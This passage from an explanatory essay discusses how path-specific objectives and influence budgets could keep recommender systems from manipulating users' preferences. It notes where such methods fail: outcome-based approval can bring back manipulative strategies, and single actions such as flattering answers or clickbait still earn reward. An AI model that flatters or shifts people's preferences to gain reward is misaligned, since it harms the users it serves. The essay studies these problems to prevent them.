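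When the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, the unwanted strategies could return. The same problem would arise in a recommender if engineers calculated "approval" from records of users' later engagement. According to the paper, the method also does not prevent single actions that earn reward and do harm, such as flattering answers. Clickbait is a similar case for recommenders.

Removing the incentive may be enough where other forces keep preferences stable, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest for political beliefs. Users could also help keep their preferences stable by ignoring some recommendations, as they do in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. This resistance would work against side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, but only if users noticed the influence, and a slow change in what someone finds interesting may be hard to notice.

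A platform could combine a path-specific objective with a limit on measured side effects, such as the influence budget that Kanwal and Tran propose. The budget would cover harm that the objective doesn't account for, while the objective would remove the recommender's incentive to seek profitable changes that the budget doesn't measure. The platform would also need to keep measuring after an intervention ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* recommends long-term measures of the whole system because the effects of the sleep campaign outlasted the campaign.
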